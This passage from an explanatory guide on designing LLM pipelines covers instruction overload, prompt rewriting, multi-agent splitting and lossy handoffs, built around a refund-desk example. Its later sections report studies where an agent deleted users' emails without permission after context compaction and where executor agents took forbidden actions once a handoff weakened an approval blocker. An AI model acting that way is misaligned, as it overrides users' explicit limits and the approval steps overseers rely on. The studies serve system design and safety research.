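Other pairs of instructions clash even though a response could satisfy both. Sonnet always complied when asked only for exactly five bullet points or only for a section on its assumptions. Asked for both, it failed every time, perhaps because it listed the assumptions as further bullet points. Of the 216 logically possible pairs, Anand and Chattaraj count 26 for Sonnet, 34 for Gemini and 23 for GPT-5-mini that succeeded together significantly less often than expected if the two instructions were independent. They put the share at about 12% of pairs, but their confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6% excludes that figure, so it is best treated as rough.

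Differences between the prompts explain most of the apparent contradiction between these clashes and Vasileva's finding that instructions fail almost independently. Vasileva's program rejected about 32% of random combinations of four instructions and 98% of combinations of twelve. It never combined a demand for pure JSON with instructions about sentences, paragraphs or bullet points, which are the kind that cause most of the conflicts in Anand and Chattaraj's pool. In both studies, conflict isn't the main reason weak models do badly. GPT-5-mini's performance fell furthest, but it had the fewest conflicting pairs, so most of its extra failures must come from the number of instructions.

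For a builder, conflicts between instructions and the number of instructions are separate problems. A conflict between just two instructions can ruin a prompt, but testing them together will reveal it and rewording can often remove it. Having too many instructions reduces performance even when every pair is compatible.

If the builder leaves a conflict in place, the model will break one of the instructions, and it may well be the one that matters more to the shop. Vasileva tested this with 444 deliberately impossible prompts. When a prompt required a word that contained a forbidden letter, models used the word in 73% to 100% of cases and avoided the letter in at most 7%. When one instruction demanded digits and another banned them, models usually followed the ban. Suppose the builder tells the writer to produce JSON for the next component to read, but leaves in the instruction to close with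 the shop's name. A JSON object has to end with a bracket, so the writer may drop the name, or add it after the bracket and make the output unreadable. The builder can remove the conflict by changing the instruction to "Put the shop's name at the end of the `reply` field."

### Rewriting the prompt

Anand and Chattaraj also tested whether a model can improve a prompt that contains many instructions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group the instructions by type, merge those that overlap, and state which takes priority when two conflict. The rewritten prompt was a numbered checklist that ended with a reminder to verify every item. The builder runs this step once and can reuse the result for every input.

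Across prompts with eight to twenty instructions, the rewrite raised GPT-5-mini's per-instruction rate by 11.0 points and Gemini's by 3.3. Sonnet's rate changed by −1.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Results were similar in a smaller trial of nine models from three companies, which used a single run and only twenty-instruction prompts. Claude Haiku gained 9 points, for example, while Claude Opus lost 2. Models with lower initial rates tended to gain more, with a correlation of −0.85 between initial rate and gain.

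The rewrite itself seems to matter, since padding the prompt or sorting its instructions by category gave the weaker models little help. Both changes hurt Sonnet, whose rate at twenty instructions fell from 63% to about 50%. These comparisons don't show whether the merging, the priority notes or the final reminder caused the improvement. Anand and Chattaraj also didn't compare the rewrite with a prompt written by a competent person, which might already have most of these features. Even after the rewrite, GPT-5-mini broke about two thirds of its instructions at the largest size. A builder who uses a small model to save money may find the rewrite worthwhile, but a stronger model did better without it.

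### Prompt length and the position of an instruction

*AGENTIF* (2025) collected prompts from real agent applications, which averaged 1,723 words and about 11.9 instructions each. It found that compliance generally declined as prompts got longer and as the number of instructions grew. But longer prompts also tend to contain more instructions, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, varying only the length of its instruction file. The file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. The agent did so in about 60% to 68% of functions in the main comparisons, and never wrote the comment without the file.

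The length of the file made no detectable difference. Compliance was 60.0% with 25 lines, 65.2% with 100, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500. McMillan's statistical analysis gave positive evidence that length had no effect, not just a lack of evidence that it had one. Moving the instruction from the top of the file to the bottom lowered compliance from 67.7% to 61.8%. That difference could be due to chance, but the study can only rule out position effects larger than about six percentage points.

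In McMillan's test, 475 extra lines did no harm, while in Vasileva's, seven extra instructions reduced the all-instructions rate to almost nothing. The results differ partly because McMillan scored only one instruction. If a file contains ten independent instructions and the agent follows each 65% of the time, it follows all ten only about 1% of the time, but a test of any single instruction still gives 65%. McMillan's added lines were also ordinary project information and conventions, and most of them would have had little bearing on the first line of a function. In Vasileva's test, every added instruction restricted the same short text, so each one made the others harder to follow.

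The study also tested contradictory instructions by adding a second file in some sessions that banned ordinary comments inside functions. The ban had no effect on how often the agent followed the target instruction (64.1% with the ban, 63.7% without it). But every function with the required comment now broke the ban, so a builder who measured only compliance with the target instruction would have missed the conflict.

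A builder can keep useful background in a prompt without much worry, at least up to a few hundred lines. If the model often breaks an instruction, deleting background is unlikely to fix the problem. Applying fewer instructions to the same output is more likely to help.

### Long sessions and conversations

In the same sessions, the odds that the agent included the comment fell by 5.6% on average with each further function it wrote. An agent that starts at 80% compliance (odds of four to one) would be at about 69% ten functions later. McMillan noticed this pattern while analysing the data and had not set out to test it, so it needs confirmation. The pattern also varied a good deal between tasks. When the agent built a new analytics page, compliance in one type of file fell from 98% for the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth. In another task, the overall trend was flat. Most sessions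 included at least one omission, and the first typically came at the fourth function, so omissions aren't limited to very long sessions.

Models can also follow instructions less accurately as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations using instructions from real chats, such as a request that all responses be snarky. It tested eleven models, ten of them open-weight. With a single instruction given in the first turn, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. With three instructions from the start, it fell by 38%. When the user began with one instruction and added two more later, it fell by 63%, but that drop reflects the added instructions as well as the length of the conversation. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single instruction. A language model judged all the answers,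 and in a separate check its verdicts were right about 94% of the time.

A newer test, *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline over shorter conversations. It spread one to three instructions over four to ten turns and scored only the final answer. Conversation length had no detectable effect, and models broke early instructions no more often than recent ones. With three instructions, however, most models passed only about a third as often as with one. Ten turns may be too few for the decline to show. The models in this test also received earlier answers that a strong model had written in advance, whereas those in SEQUOR continued from their own. When a model continues from its own answers, any mistake stays in its context on every later turn, and Sinha and colleagues found that such mistakes lead to more.

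*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a study of conversations with up to 20 turns, in which repeating all the instructions at the end of the input raised the share that models followed by an average of 22.3 percentage points. In SEQUOR, models recovered their initial accuracy whenever the user replaced an old instruction with a new one, but their accuracy then declined faster than before.

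The refund desk can avoid the problem by giving each letter a fresh call with the full prompt. If it fed the whole day's letters into one conversation to save tokens, the thirtieth customer might get a worse reply than the first for reasons unrelated to the letter.

### How many instructions are too many?

Kutomanov tries to give each model a single number, its "instruction capacity", which is how many rules it can apply with a given accuracy. Each rule in the test replaces one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules are all alike and don't interfere with each other. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, could apply 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

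Such numbers depend heavily on the kind of instruction. Kutomanov also describes IFScale, a test in which models must write a business report that includes every word on a list of up to 500. With 500 words on the list, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. As the list grew, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed almost flawless up to a point and then dropped quickly, Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of it early. With 150 to 200 words, models omitted later words noticeably more often than earlier ones, so position can matter when a list is long enough.

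In *ComplexIF*, however, most models failed when given just three instructions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed every program-checked instruction in only 48.4% of the tasks, although a strong model had solved each task at least once while Xu and colleagues were building the test. The instructions are harder than including a word, and an answer counts only if everything in it is right.

Results also depend heavily on how compliance is checked. Kutomanov reports that in *When Instructions Multiply*, a language model judged that answers had followed all ten instructions 65.7% of the time, whereas a program found that only 21.3% had. Kutomanov also reports that GPT-5 satisfied every requirement in 77.9% of the expert-written conversations in AdvancedIF, which have up to 20 requirements each. Those requirements are closer to what people really ask for, but a language model was the judge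 there too, so the rate may be overstated.

Newer models do well when each instruction applies to only part of the output. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) gave models as many as 80 instructions for drafting a document. In most tasks, each instruction applied to one section, such as "write this section in German". On these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.94, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.90 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.88, where 1 means full compliance. When every instruction applied to the whole document, the same models scored 0.66, 0.72 and 0.65, although those tasks had far fewer instructions.

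The two kinds of task differ in other ways, so scope may not explain the whole gap. The small model GPT-5 nano even did better on the tasks without sections, where it had fewer instructions. Goldstein and colleagues tested scope more directly by keeping the number of instructions in a section fixed and adding more elsewhere in the document. The section's score fell by 0.4% to 1.5% per step for strong models and by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. Strong models can apparently ignore instructions that don't concern the passage they are writing, which fits McMillan's result for long files.

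All these scores are weighted averages over single instructions, so they resemble per-instruction rates. If failures were independent, a model that follows each instruction 91% of the time would follow all twenty in a prompt only about 15% of the time. Recent progress has therefore made long lists of instructions far more usable for work that tolerates a few mistakes, but has helped less with work that a single mistake would spoil.

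The writer has to follow all eight instructions in the same 120 words. The builder can narrow the scope of most of them by fixing the order of the reply. The first sentence gives the decision and the order number, the second names the rule, and the last line has the link and the shop's name. Five of the instructions then apply to one place each, while the word limit and the two prohibitions still cover the whole reply. Goldstein and colleagues tested documents with sections, so the builder has to measure whether this also works for a six-sentence letter.

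## Dividing the work among components

When a prompt holds more instructions than a model can reliably follow, builders usually split the task across several calls, each with a shorter prompt. The refund desk already does this. A single call that read the letter, applied the policy and drafted the reply would need the extraction rules, the refund policy and the writer's eight instructions in one prompt.

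Splitting the work helps most when the instructions concern different outputs. The writer doesn't need the rule about converting foreign currencies, which doesn't affect how a reply should sound. Splitting does little for the writer's eight instructions, which all apply to the same 120-word reply. If one call drafted the reply under four of them and another revised it under the other four, the second call might delete the order number or make the text too long. To prevent this, the builder would have to give the second call the first four instructions as well.

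A survey, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), lists other benefits. The builder can give each component only the tools it needs, several components can work in parallel, and the division of responsibility is explicit. At the refund desk, only the executor has the payment tool, so the reader can't pay anyone, even if a letter influences what it writes. The builder can also check the work at each handoff. The drawbacks the survey lists are extra computation, repeated evidence, errors that spread from one role to the next, and difficulty in telling which component made an important choice.

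Splitting a task also adds a step that can fail, and even small failure rates compound. On accuracy alone, the split is worthwhile only if a single call doing both jobs would fail more often than the two steps combined.

### What later stages can no longer see

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, isolated one drawback of dividing work among components. They had models solve mathematics problems in a pipeline of four calls. The first call lists the numerical quantities and the question, the next writes the arithmetic expressions to compute, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format.

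Bu and colleagues ran a multi-stage pipeline in two versions. In the strict version, each call after the first sees only what the previous call wrote. In the full version, it also sees the original problem. Both versions use the same model, stages, prompts and limit on output length, so the difference in accuracy shows how much accuracy is lost by hiding the problem from the later stages. They call this difference the decomposition tax. They measured it on 21 open-weight models, using 200 problems from each of the benchmarks MATH-500 and GSM-Hard. They also gave each model the whole problem in a single call.

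The largest tax in the study's main comparison was 40.5 percentage points, for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. The table compares that model with the three newest models in the study on the same benchmark.

| Model | Strict pipeline | Full pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

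Of the 20 models that ran this pipeline with the standard output limit, 17 had a tax clearly above zero on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard.

Such a loss could arise with a problem that says one pipe fills a tank in six hours and a second pipe works twice as fast. If the next call receives only a list containing "6 hours" and "2", it has both numbers but no information about what the 2 refers to.

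The extra text that the full version gives each call might have helped for some reason other than its content. To test this, Bu and colleagues ran a placebo on GSM-Hard with three models. They replaced all but at most one of the problem's words with blanks and kept its layout and word count. The placebo had at least 60% of the extra tokens, but accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 point, so on this benchmark the later calls needed the content of the problem. Showing half of the problem recovered almost none of the loss, and showing three quarters recovered between 15% and 40%. A builder who passes on only an excerpt to save tokens may therefore recover very little accuracy.

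### The wording of one stage

The size of the tax depended heavily on what a single stage was told to pass on. In a three-stage pipeline, Bu and colleagues varied whether one stage had to keep the relationships between the quantities, and whether it wrote prose or a list. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, the tax in percentage points was:

| What the stage passes on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
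| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

For this model, which is an extreme case, adding the words "every relationship stated between them" to the list instruction cut the tax from 36.5 points to 7.0. The same phrase lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. Across the nine models, keeping the relationships lowered the tax on MATH-500 by an average of 6.3 points, and writing prose lowered it by 5.2.

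A builder who tested only the list-writing stage would have found nothing wrong, because the stage followed its prompt and produced a tidy list of quantities. The fault was in the prompt, but it showed only in the answers from later stages.

### Where to show the problem again

Sometimes a builder can show the original text to only one later stage. Bu and colleagues compared two choices in a pipeline whose first handoff restated the problem and whose second, lossy handoff reduced it to a list. Showing the problem to the stage after the lossy handoff worked better than showing it to the stage before, for all seven models on both benchmarks, even though the later stage depends on the earlier one's output. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, the later position raised accuracy by 23.5 points, almost as much as the 25.0 gained by showing the problem to every stage, while the earlier position lowered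 accuracy by 2.5 points.

The earlier stage may already have had a good restatement, then discarded the relationships when it wrote its list. That would explain why extra information at that point did not help the stage that had to work from the list.

Bu and colleagues also tried to predict from the prompts alone which stage would suffer most, but the rule they had fixed in advance failed on new pipelines. A builder therefore has to find the weak point by experiment, giving the original text to one stage at a time and comparing the final results.

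Showing the problem again doesn't make the pipeline better than a single call. In runs where the single call led the strict pipeline by more than five points, this repair recovered a median of 63% of the gap. For the four-stage design, the full pipeline still averaged 12 points below the single call and beat it in only 17 of 104 comparisons.

There is little reason to expect losses of 40 points at the refund desk, because both main benchmarks are mathematical, the models have at most 24 billion parameters, and the researchers wrote the pipelines by hand. On a non-mathematical task, the loss was smaller in all four comparisons, though these covered only two models. The strict version also hides all earlier outputs except the latest, which may account for some of the loss. In a 2023 experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, cited by Bu and colleagues, a Claude-family model averaged 85.6%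 accuracy on four question-answering tasks when it answered subquestions in one context and 81.8% when it answered them in separate contexts.

### How systems of several agents fail

A divided system can also fail for reasons other than hidden information. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies these failures. It examines traces, which are records of complete runs, from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems, and presents MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes. Expert annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

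MAST has three categories, and Cemri and colleagues report each one's share of the failures in a collection of 1,642 traces:

- Specification and system design accounts for 44.2%. An agent might disobey the task description or repeat a step.
- Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3%. An agent might ignore what another one told it, or guess when it should have asked.
- Verification accounts for 23.5%. The system might finish without checking its result properly.

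One run can fail in several ways, so these shares don't give the probability that a run fails in a particular way. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) counted the same collection by trace and found specification failures in 58.1% of traces, misalignment in 53.3% and verification failures in 55.2%, so the three are almost equally common.

The taxonomy also reflects the systems it came from. As *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out, the agents in those systems shared a workspace and an orchestrator, the component that assigns and coordinates the work. Some MAST failures, such as a lost conversation history, don't occur when each agent keeps its own private context. Other failures occur only with private contexts, such as one agent never finding out what another can do.

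Cemri and colleagues compared improving the prompts with changing the structure, meaning which agents exist and how they communicate. ChatDev, a system whose agents act as the staff of a software company, succeeded on 25.0% of its tasks. Better prompts raised this to 34.4%, and a new structure raised it to 40.6%. With AG2, a framework for conversations between agents, better prompts helped more than a new structure. They raised its score with GPT-4 from 84.75% to 89.75%, while a new structure raised it to only 85.50%.

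These results come from models that are long out of date, and two systems are too few to show whether prompts or structure matter more in general. But ChatDev still failed on more than half its tasks after either repair. A builder whose system performs badly should try both repairs, and also try having one agent do the whole job.

### When a team beats one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that last comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing nine models on six benchmarks (eight models on two of them). They ran each model as a single agent and in four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a final step joined their outputs. Centralized teams had an orchestrator, decentralized teams discussed the task among themselves, and hybrid teams had an orchestrator and also discussed the task. The researchers kept the prompts and tools the same throughout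 and matched the amount of computation.

The table gives average success rates for the single agent and for whichever team did best on each benchmark. Choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results biases the comparison in the teams' favor.

| Benchmark task | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) |
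| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

The two extremes show that a task is easier to divide when its parts don't depend on each other. In financial analysis, one agent can study regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. None of them has to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combines what they find. Crafting an item in Minecraft may take only three moves, each dependent on the one before. Centralized teams still assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the inventory, although finding the recipe takes only a moment and every agent could already see the inventory.

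Averaged over all six benchmarks, a single agent scored 46.6%, centralized teams 46.3%, and decentralized teams 47.7%. These two kinds of team took almost four times as many turns as the single agent. Independent teams scored lowest, at 37.0%.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These factors are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the execution logs, rather than the increase in failed tasks. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a factor of about 1.2.

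The paper also proposes a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. It presents this as its most robust finding, but the statistical support is weaker than that. The coefficient that survives both of its stricter tests shows only that scores are higher on tasks that single agents already do well. The threshold rests on a different coefficient, for how the benefit of more agents changes with the single agent's score, which isn't significant after correcting for testing many predictors. There are also exceptions, such as OpenAI's models, which scored 46.5% alone on financial analysis and 79% in centralized teams. The rule fit 94% of the 16 cases on the software and command-line benchmarks, so it is a reasonable first guess, but whether the task divides into independent parts seems more important.

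Other comparisons favour starting with one agent. *PACE* (2026) gathered about 700 comparisons from earlier studies. Multi-agent systems outperformed a single model that answered once in 37% of cases, and scored 3.2 points lower on average. Half of these comparisons come from one study, and weighting each study equally shrinks the deficit to 1.0 point. Multi-agent systems did worse against a single model that could generate several answers, outperforming it in only 24% of cases and scoring 5.1 points lower.

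Whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent can depend on the computing budget. *PACE* describes an experiment in which teams led by 7.7 points when the limit was 100 thinking tokens, which cut off the single agent's reasoning. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent led. A builder who sees a team win should therefore test the single agent with the same budget before choosing the team.

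### What survives each layer

One theoretical argument for using a single agent is that a summary can't contain more information about a task than the material it summarises, so a handoff can only preserve information or lose it. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) attributes this argument to Tran and Kiela, and weighs it against the fact that agents make more mistakes as a run gets longer. In its model, splitting a task into single steps works better beyond a certain length, but only if the error rate in a long run eventually exceeds a fresh agent's by more than the error a handoff adds. Splitting was clearly better for the system that completed a million-step task without an error.

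He put numbers on a related question, which is how many of the facts that agents discover reach the agent that writes the final answer. Suppose an agent that receives *b* findings keeps each of them with probability C·b^(−δ). The constant C is the chance of keeping a finding that arrives alone, and δ describes how quickly that chance falls as the context fills up. One agent that receives all N findings then keeps, on average,

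N · C·N^(−δ) = C·N^(1−δ)

In a system with two layers, each agent handles only √N items, but a finding has to survive twice. The expected number that get through is

N · (C·(√N)^(−δ))² = C²·N^(1−δ)

Smaller contexts reduce the loss at each layer, but the loss occurs twice, and the total effect of crowding is the same. The only difference is an additional factor of C, which can't exceed 1, so in this model splitting the work never helps more findings get through.

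From 600 records of research agents at work, He estimated δ at 0.34 and C at 0.571. A second layer also requires the first agent to brief the others, and He estimated from the MAST traces that about one brief in sixteen goes off-target. Based on these estimates, a two-layer system would keep 53.6% as many findings as a single agent, or about 6 out of 100 instead of 12.

C is probably too pessimistic for a well-designed handoff, because it was measured by how often a single search result appeared in the agent's next turn, and useless results were counted as lost just like useful ones. The estimate for briefs depends largely on data from one framework.

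The second half of He's argument favours splitting the work. When an agent hands a subtask to another, mistakes in the second agent's context disappear with it unless they reach its summary, while mistakes in the main agent's context stay for the whole run. If each item that enters the main agent's context has a 2% chance of being wrong, 100 raw findings will all be correct only 13% of the time, compared with 82% for ten summaries. When He weighs this benefit against the loss of findings, two or three layers are best for most realistic task sizes.

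This calculation overstates the benefit of layers. It assumes that a summary of ten findings is as likely to be wrong as a single finding, and it counts any error in the main context as a complete failure. On these assumptions, 70.1% of the 7,244 coding sessions that He examined should have used at least two layers, but only 7.8% involved any delegation. He thinks the treatment of errors is probably the flaw.

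Cost is a more useful guide to when to split the work. An agent rereads its context on every turn, so long runs become disproportionately expensive, and splitting them saves money that can pay for more searching. He estimates that, at equal spending, two layers of agents start to outperform a single agent at about 403 findings. A large research project can produce that many, but a letter about a coffee machine contains perhaps a dozen relevant facts.

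Adding agents also eventually reduces efficiency. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in web development, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, while total use kept rising as agents were added.

### What stronger models change

One of the main reasons to split a job is that a single call can't manage all of it, but this reason weakens as models get stronger. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) had models produce formal descriptions that must obey a strict syntax. DeepSeek-V4 produced valid output in five of ten runs as a single agent and in all ten when several agents shared the work. Qwen3-max went from none to eight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced valid output every time on its own, so splitting could not raise its success rate. The improvement for the other two came from a loop that checked and repaired the output.

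The accuracy lost to a bad handoff has fallen less. Bu and colleagues compared their three newest models with three older ones and found that the average loss on MATH-500 dropped from 33.8 points to 23.2. But gemma-4-12B, which solved 86.5% of the problems in one call, still lost 37.0 points when the later stages couldn't see the problem. A better model can't recover a fact that the previous stage left out unless it can infer that fact from the rest. It is harder to say how much the strongest commercial models would lose, because none of the models in the study is nearly as capable.

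The newest models in Kim and colleagues' main comparison were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. If the 45% rule holds even roughly, many more tasks will now be past the point where extra agents help. A pipeline that suited an older model may therefore hinder a newer one, and a builder who changes models should test again whether some calls can be merged.

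Other reasons for splitting the work don't depend on how capable the model is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says that using several agents is easiest to justify when the parts really differ, for example in their permissions or expertise. However good the refund desk's model becomes, the shop will still want the component that reads customers' letters to have no access to the payment tool.

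### One call or two for the reader and checker

The case for separating the reader from the checker is less obvious. Both are model calls without dangerous tools, both work on the same short letter, and the checker depends entirely on the reader. According to Kim and colleagues' results, sequential work like this gains little from being divided.

The builder tests four designs on 1,000 letters for which the staff have agreed on the right decision. Of these, 940 are ordinary letters that can be decided from the order number, purchase date and amount. The other 60 contain something else that matters, such as a date with two possible readings or a mention of an injury. The reader's instructions take 300 tokens, the checker's take 500, and an average letter takes 400. All figures are illustrative.

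| Design | Wrong decisions, 940 ordinary letters | Wrong decisions, 60 awkward letters | Input tokens per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call does both jobs | 11 | 9 | 1,200 |
| Two calls, checker sees only the three facts | 10 | 41 | 1,250 |
| Two calls, reader adds a note on anything unusual | 10 | 17 | 1,280 |
| Two calls, checker also sees the letter | 10 | 8 | 1,650 |

The second design works as well as the others on ordinary letters. It fails on the awkward ones because the reader turns "03/04" into 3 April, and nothing passed to the checker shows that the customer wrote anything else. The note in the third design works like the phrase about relationships in Bu and colleagues' experiment and recovers most of the loss, but the reader has to identify what is unusual without access to the refund policy.

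The first design makes 20 wrong decisions and the last makes 18, a difference too small to show that either is more accurate. If accuracy were all that mattered, the shop should use one call and save more than a quarter of the input tokens.

The builder keeps two calls so that ordinary code can run between them. Once the reader has produced an order number, the code can look it up and stop the letter if no such order exists, before the checker makes its decision. A single call could also list the facts before its decision, but if the lookup then failed, the decision would already rest on a wrong fact and the desk would have to rerun the whole call. Separate calls will also make it easier to replace the checker's date comparison with code and leave only the awkward letters to a model.

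The checker therefore still receives the letter along with the three facts. The customer's account of a ruined birthday party may influence its decision, a drawback the test didn't measure. If the shop never adds the lookup or the date comparison, it will be paying for a second call that doesn't improve its decisions, and it should merge the two calls.

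## Passing rules and findings between components

The refund desk's checker may find that a refund still needs a manager's approval. The executor must then withhold the payment, and the writer must not promise it. Neither applies the refund policy, so both depend on how the handoff describes the missing approval. "Approval is missing, so do not pay" and "approval is still to be confirmed" convey the same fact, but only the first includes the instruction not to pay.

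### Mentioned but no longer binding

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested how often a requirement loses its force in this way. They invented office tasks, such as sharing a restricted document or exporting customer data. Each task had a blocker, an unmet condition that forbids an action until somebody resolves it. A reviewer with the full policy identified the blocker, a model turned the review into a handoff, and an executor chose an action based on the handoff and the goal, without seeing the policy. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, so any failure arose after the review.

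The study describes a blocker by four fields:

- The stop status says whether the action is forbidden for now.
- The prerequisite is the condition that somebody has to meet first.
- The owner is the person or role with the authority to resolve it.
- The fallback is what the next component may do in the meantime.

Sun and colleagues call a blocker deactivated when the handoff weakens it, for example by calling it a formality, or loses information needed to act on it. They compared several ways of writing the handoff:

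| How the handoff treats the blocker | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Passes it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortens it but keeps a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Cites a similar past case (precedent substitution) | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fits it into an existing plan (plan assimilation) | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Leaves the approval for the next component to settle (ownership deferral) | 76.7% | 60.8% |
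| Summarises it several times in a row (multihop compression) | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Multihop compression damaged more handoffs than ownership deferral did but led to about half as many forbidden actions. A handoff damaged by compression may still contain enough to make the executor hesitate, whereas one that defers ownership leaves the executor with a decision it has no authority to make. A builder who counts only forbidden actions will therefore miss much of the damage.

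These rates don't estimate how often ordinary systems fail, because the tasks are synthetic and the researchers deliberately induced each kind of distortion. They also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking, so an executor that read "approval is a formality" and went ahead was following its instructions. The rates also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro chose one in 58.3% of runs when it reasoned before answering.

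In a separate comparison with 48 runs per version, a light summary deactivated a quarter of the blockers and caused no forbidden actions. The version that the study calls a normal handoff simulated two rounds of summarising. It deactivated every blocker, and the executor chose a forbidden action in 54.2% of runs.

### Repairing the handoff or warning its reader

When a handoff loses information, a builder can restore it or make the executor more careful. Sun and colleagues tried both on the same 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each handoff twice.

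| Change | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Restore all four fields | 99.2% | 0% |
| Restore all but the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Restore all but the fallback | 91.4% | 0% |
| Tell the executor to check for authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |

The stop status mattered most. In another test, adding it alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the prerequisite left them at 73.4%. The message "security review not yet complete" shows an executor that the review is unfinished, but not that the document has to wait.

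The authorisation prompt worked almost as well as the full repair, and a stricter version reduced forbidden actions to zero. It adds one sentence and needs no change to the earlier components. But it left 95.3% of the handoffs with a deactivated blocker, so any other component that read them would still be misled. At the refund desk, an executor with this prompt would withhold the money, but the writer, reading the same handoff, would tell the customer it was on its way.

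### What summaries drop

A long-running agent also hands work to itself. When its context is nearly full, many systems replace the history with a summary, a step called compaction, and the agent continues from the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but added "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30, and in 28 of those the instruction was missing from the summary.

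When the user repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The researchers describe one session in which the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting emails. If other summaries did the same, the repeated instruction conflicted with a wrong description of the task.

Wang and colleagues then inserted single instructions of this kind into histories of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries kept 17% of the instructions on average. Asking the summarising model to preserve them helped, but on long chat histories it still kept fewer than 40%. A separate component that extracted the instructions and attached them to the finished summary kept 90.3% on the same histories.

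Losses are smaller in real work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints that users gave coding agents in real sessions and found that compaction kept around 81%. But compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to avoid, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Builders most need to pass on these instructions explicitly, because an agent can recover a description of the product from its own unfinished code, but the code contains no trace of a rule such as "ask me before deleting anything".

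Repeated summarising makes the loss worse. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) had agents pass on rules they had worked out themselves, and found a loss for all six models tested. Most of it came from summarising earlier summaries, and it disappeared when the agents wrote each summary from the original record.

Exact wording can be lost between components as easily as a rule can. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can build working agents for businesses. In its set-up, an orchestrator passed the coding to a second component that received only the orchestrator's written instructions. The orchestrator had the name of the field in which attached documents would arrive, `file_data`, but in one build it told the coder only that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The coder therefore guessed other field names,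 and the finished agent never read the contracts it was supposed to review.

The orchestrator lost this field name in 29 of 292 builds, or 9.9%. All 29 were among the 126 builds that had to read attachments, and 24 came from one task, reviewing documents for compliance. On that task, builds that lost the name scored 0.18 on average, and builds that kept it scored 0.44. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the name in 18 builds each, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in 4, and the small model GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8.

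A strong model can therefore make a free-text handoff dependable in this respect. But Srivastava and colleagues could count only losses that leave a literal trace in the code, and they suspect that the orchestrator also failed to pass on other context, such as rules for the task. They plan to give the coder the interface specification as a file, so that no model has to copy it. Accuracy drops for the same reason when later stages can't see the original problem, and the same remedy also works there.

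### False findings that pick up support

A handoff can also pass on false information. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed such errors through a four-component pipeline. The first component extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report, and the last reviewed it for consistency without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures after the first stage.

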